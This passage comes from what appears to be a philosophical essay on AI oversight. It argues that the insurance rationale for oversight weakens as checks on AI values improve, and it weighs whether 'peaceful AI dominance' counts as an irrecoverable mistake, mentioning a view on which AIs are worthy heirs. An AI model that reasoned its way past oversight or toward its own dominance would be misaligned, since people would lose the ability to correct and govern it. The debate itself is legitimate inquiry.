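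This argument treats oversight as insurance against bad AI values, so it weakens as people get better at checking what AIs value. An objection based on freedom would remain even if every check found good values. Askell and colleagues also write that humanity need not get everything about the transition to advanced AI right, but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Peaceful AI dominance is irrecoverable by definition, so whether the warning applies depends on whether such dominance is a mistake. Someone who thinks the AIs would be worthy heirs could deny that it is, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves could call it a mistake even if the AIs' values were excellent.
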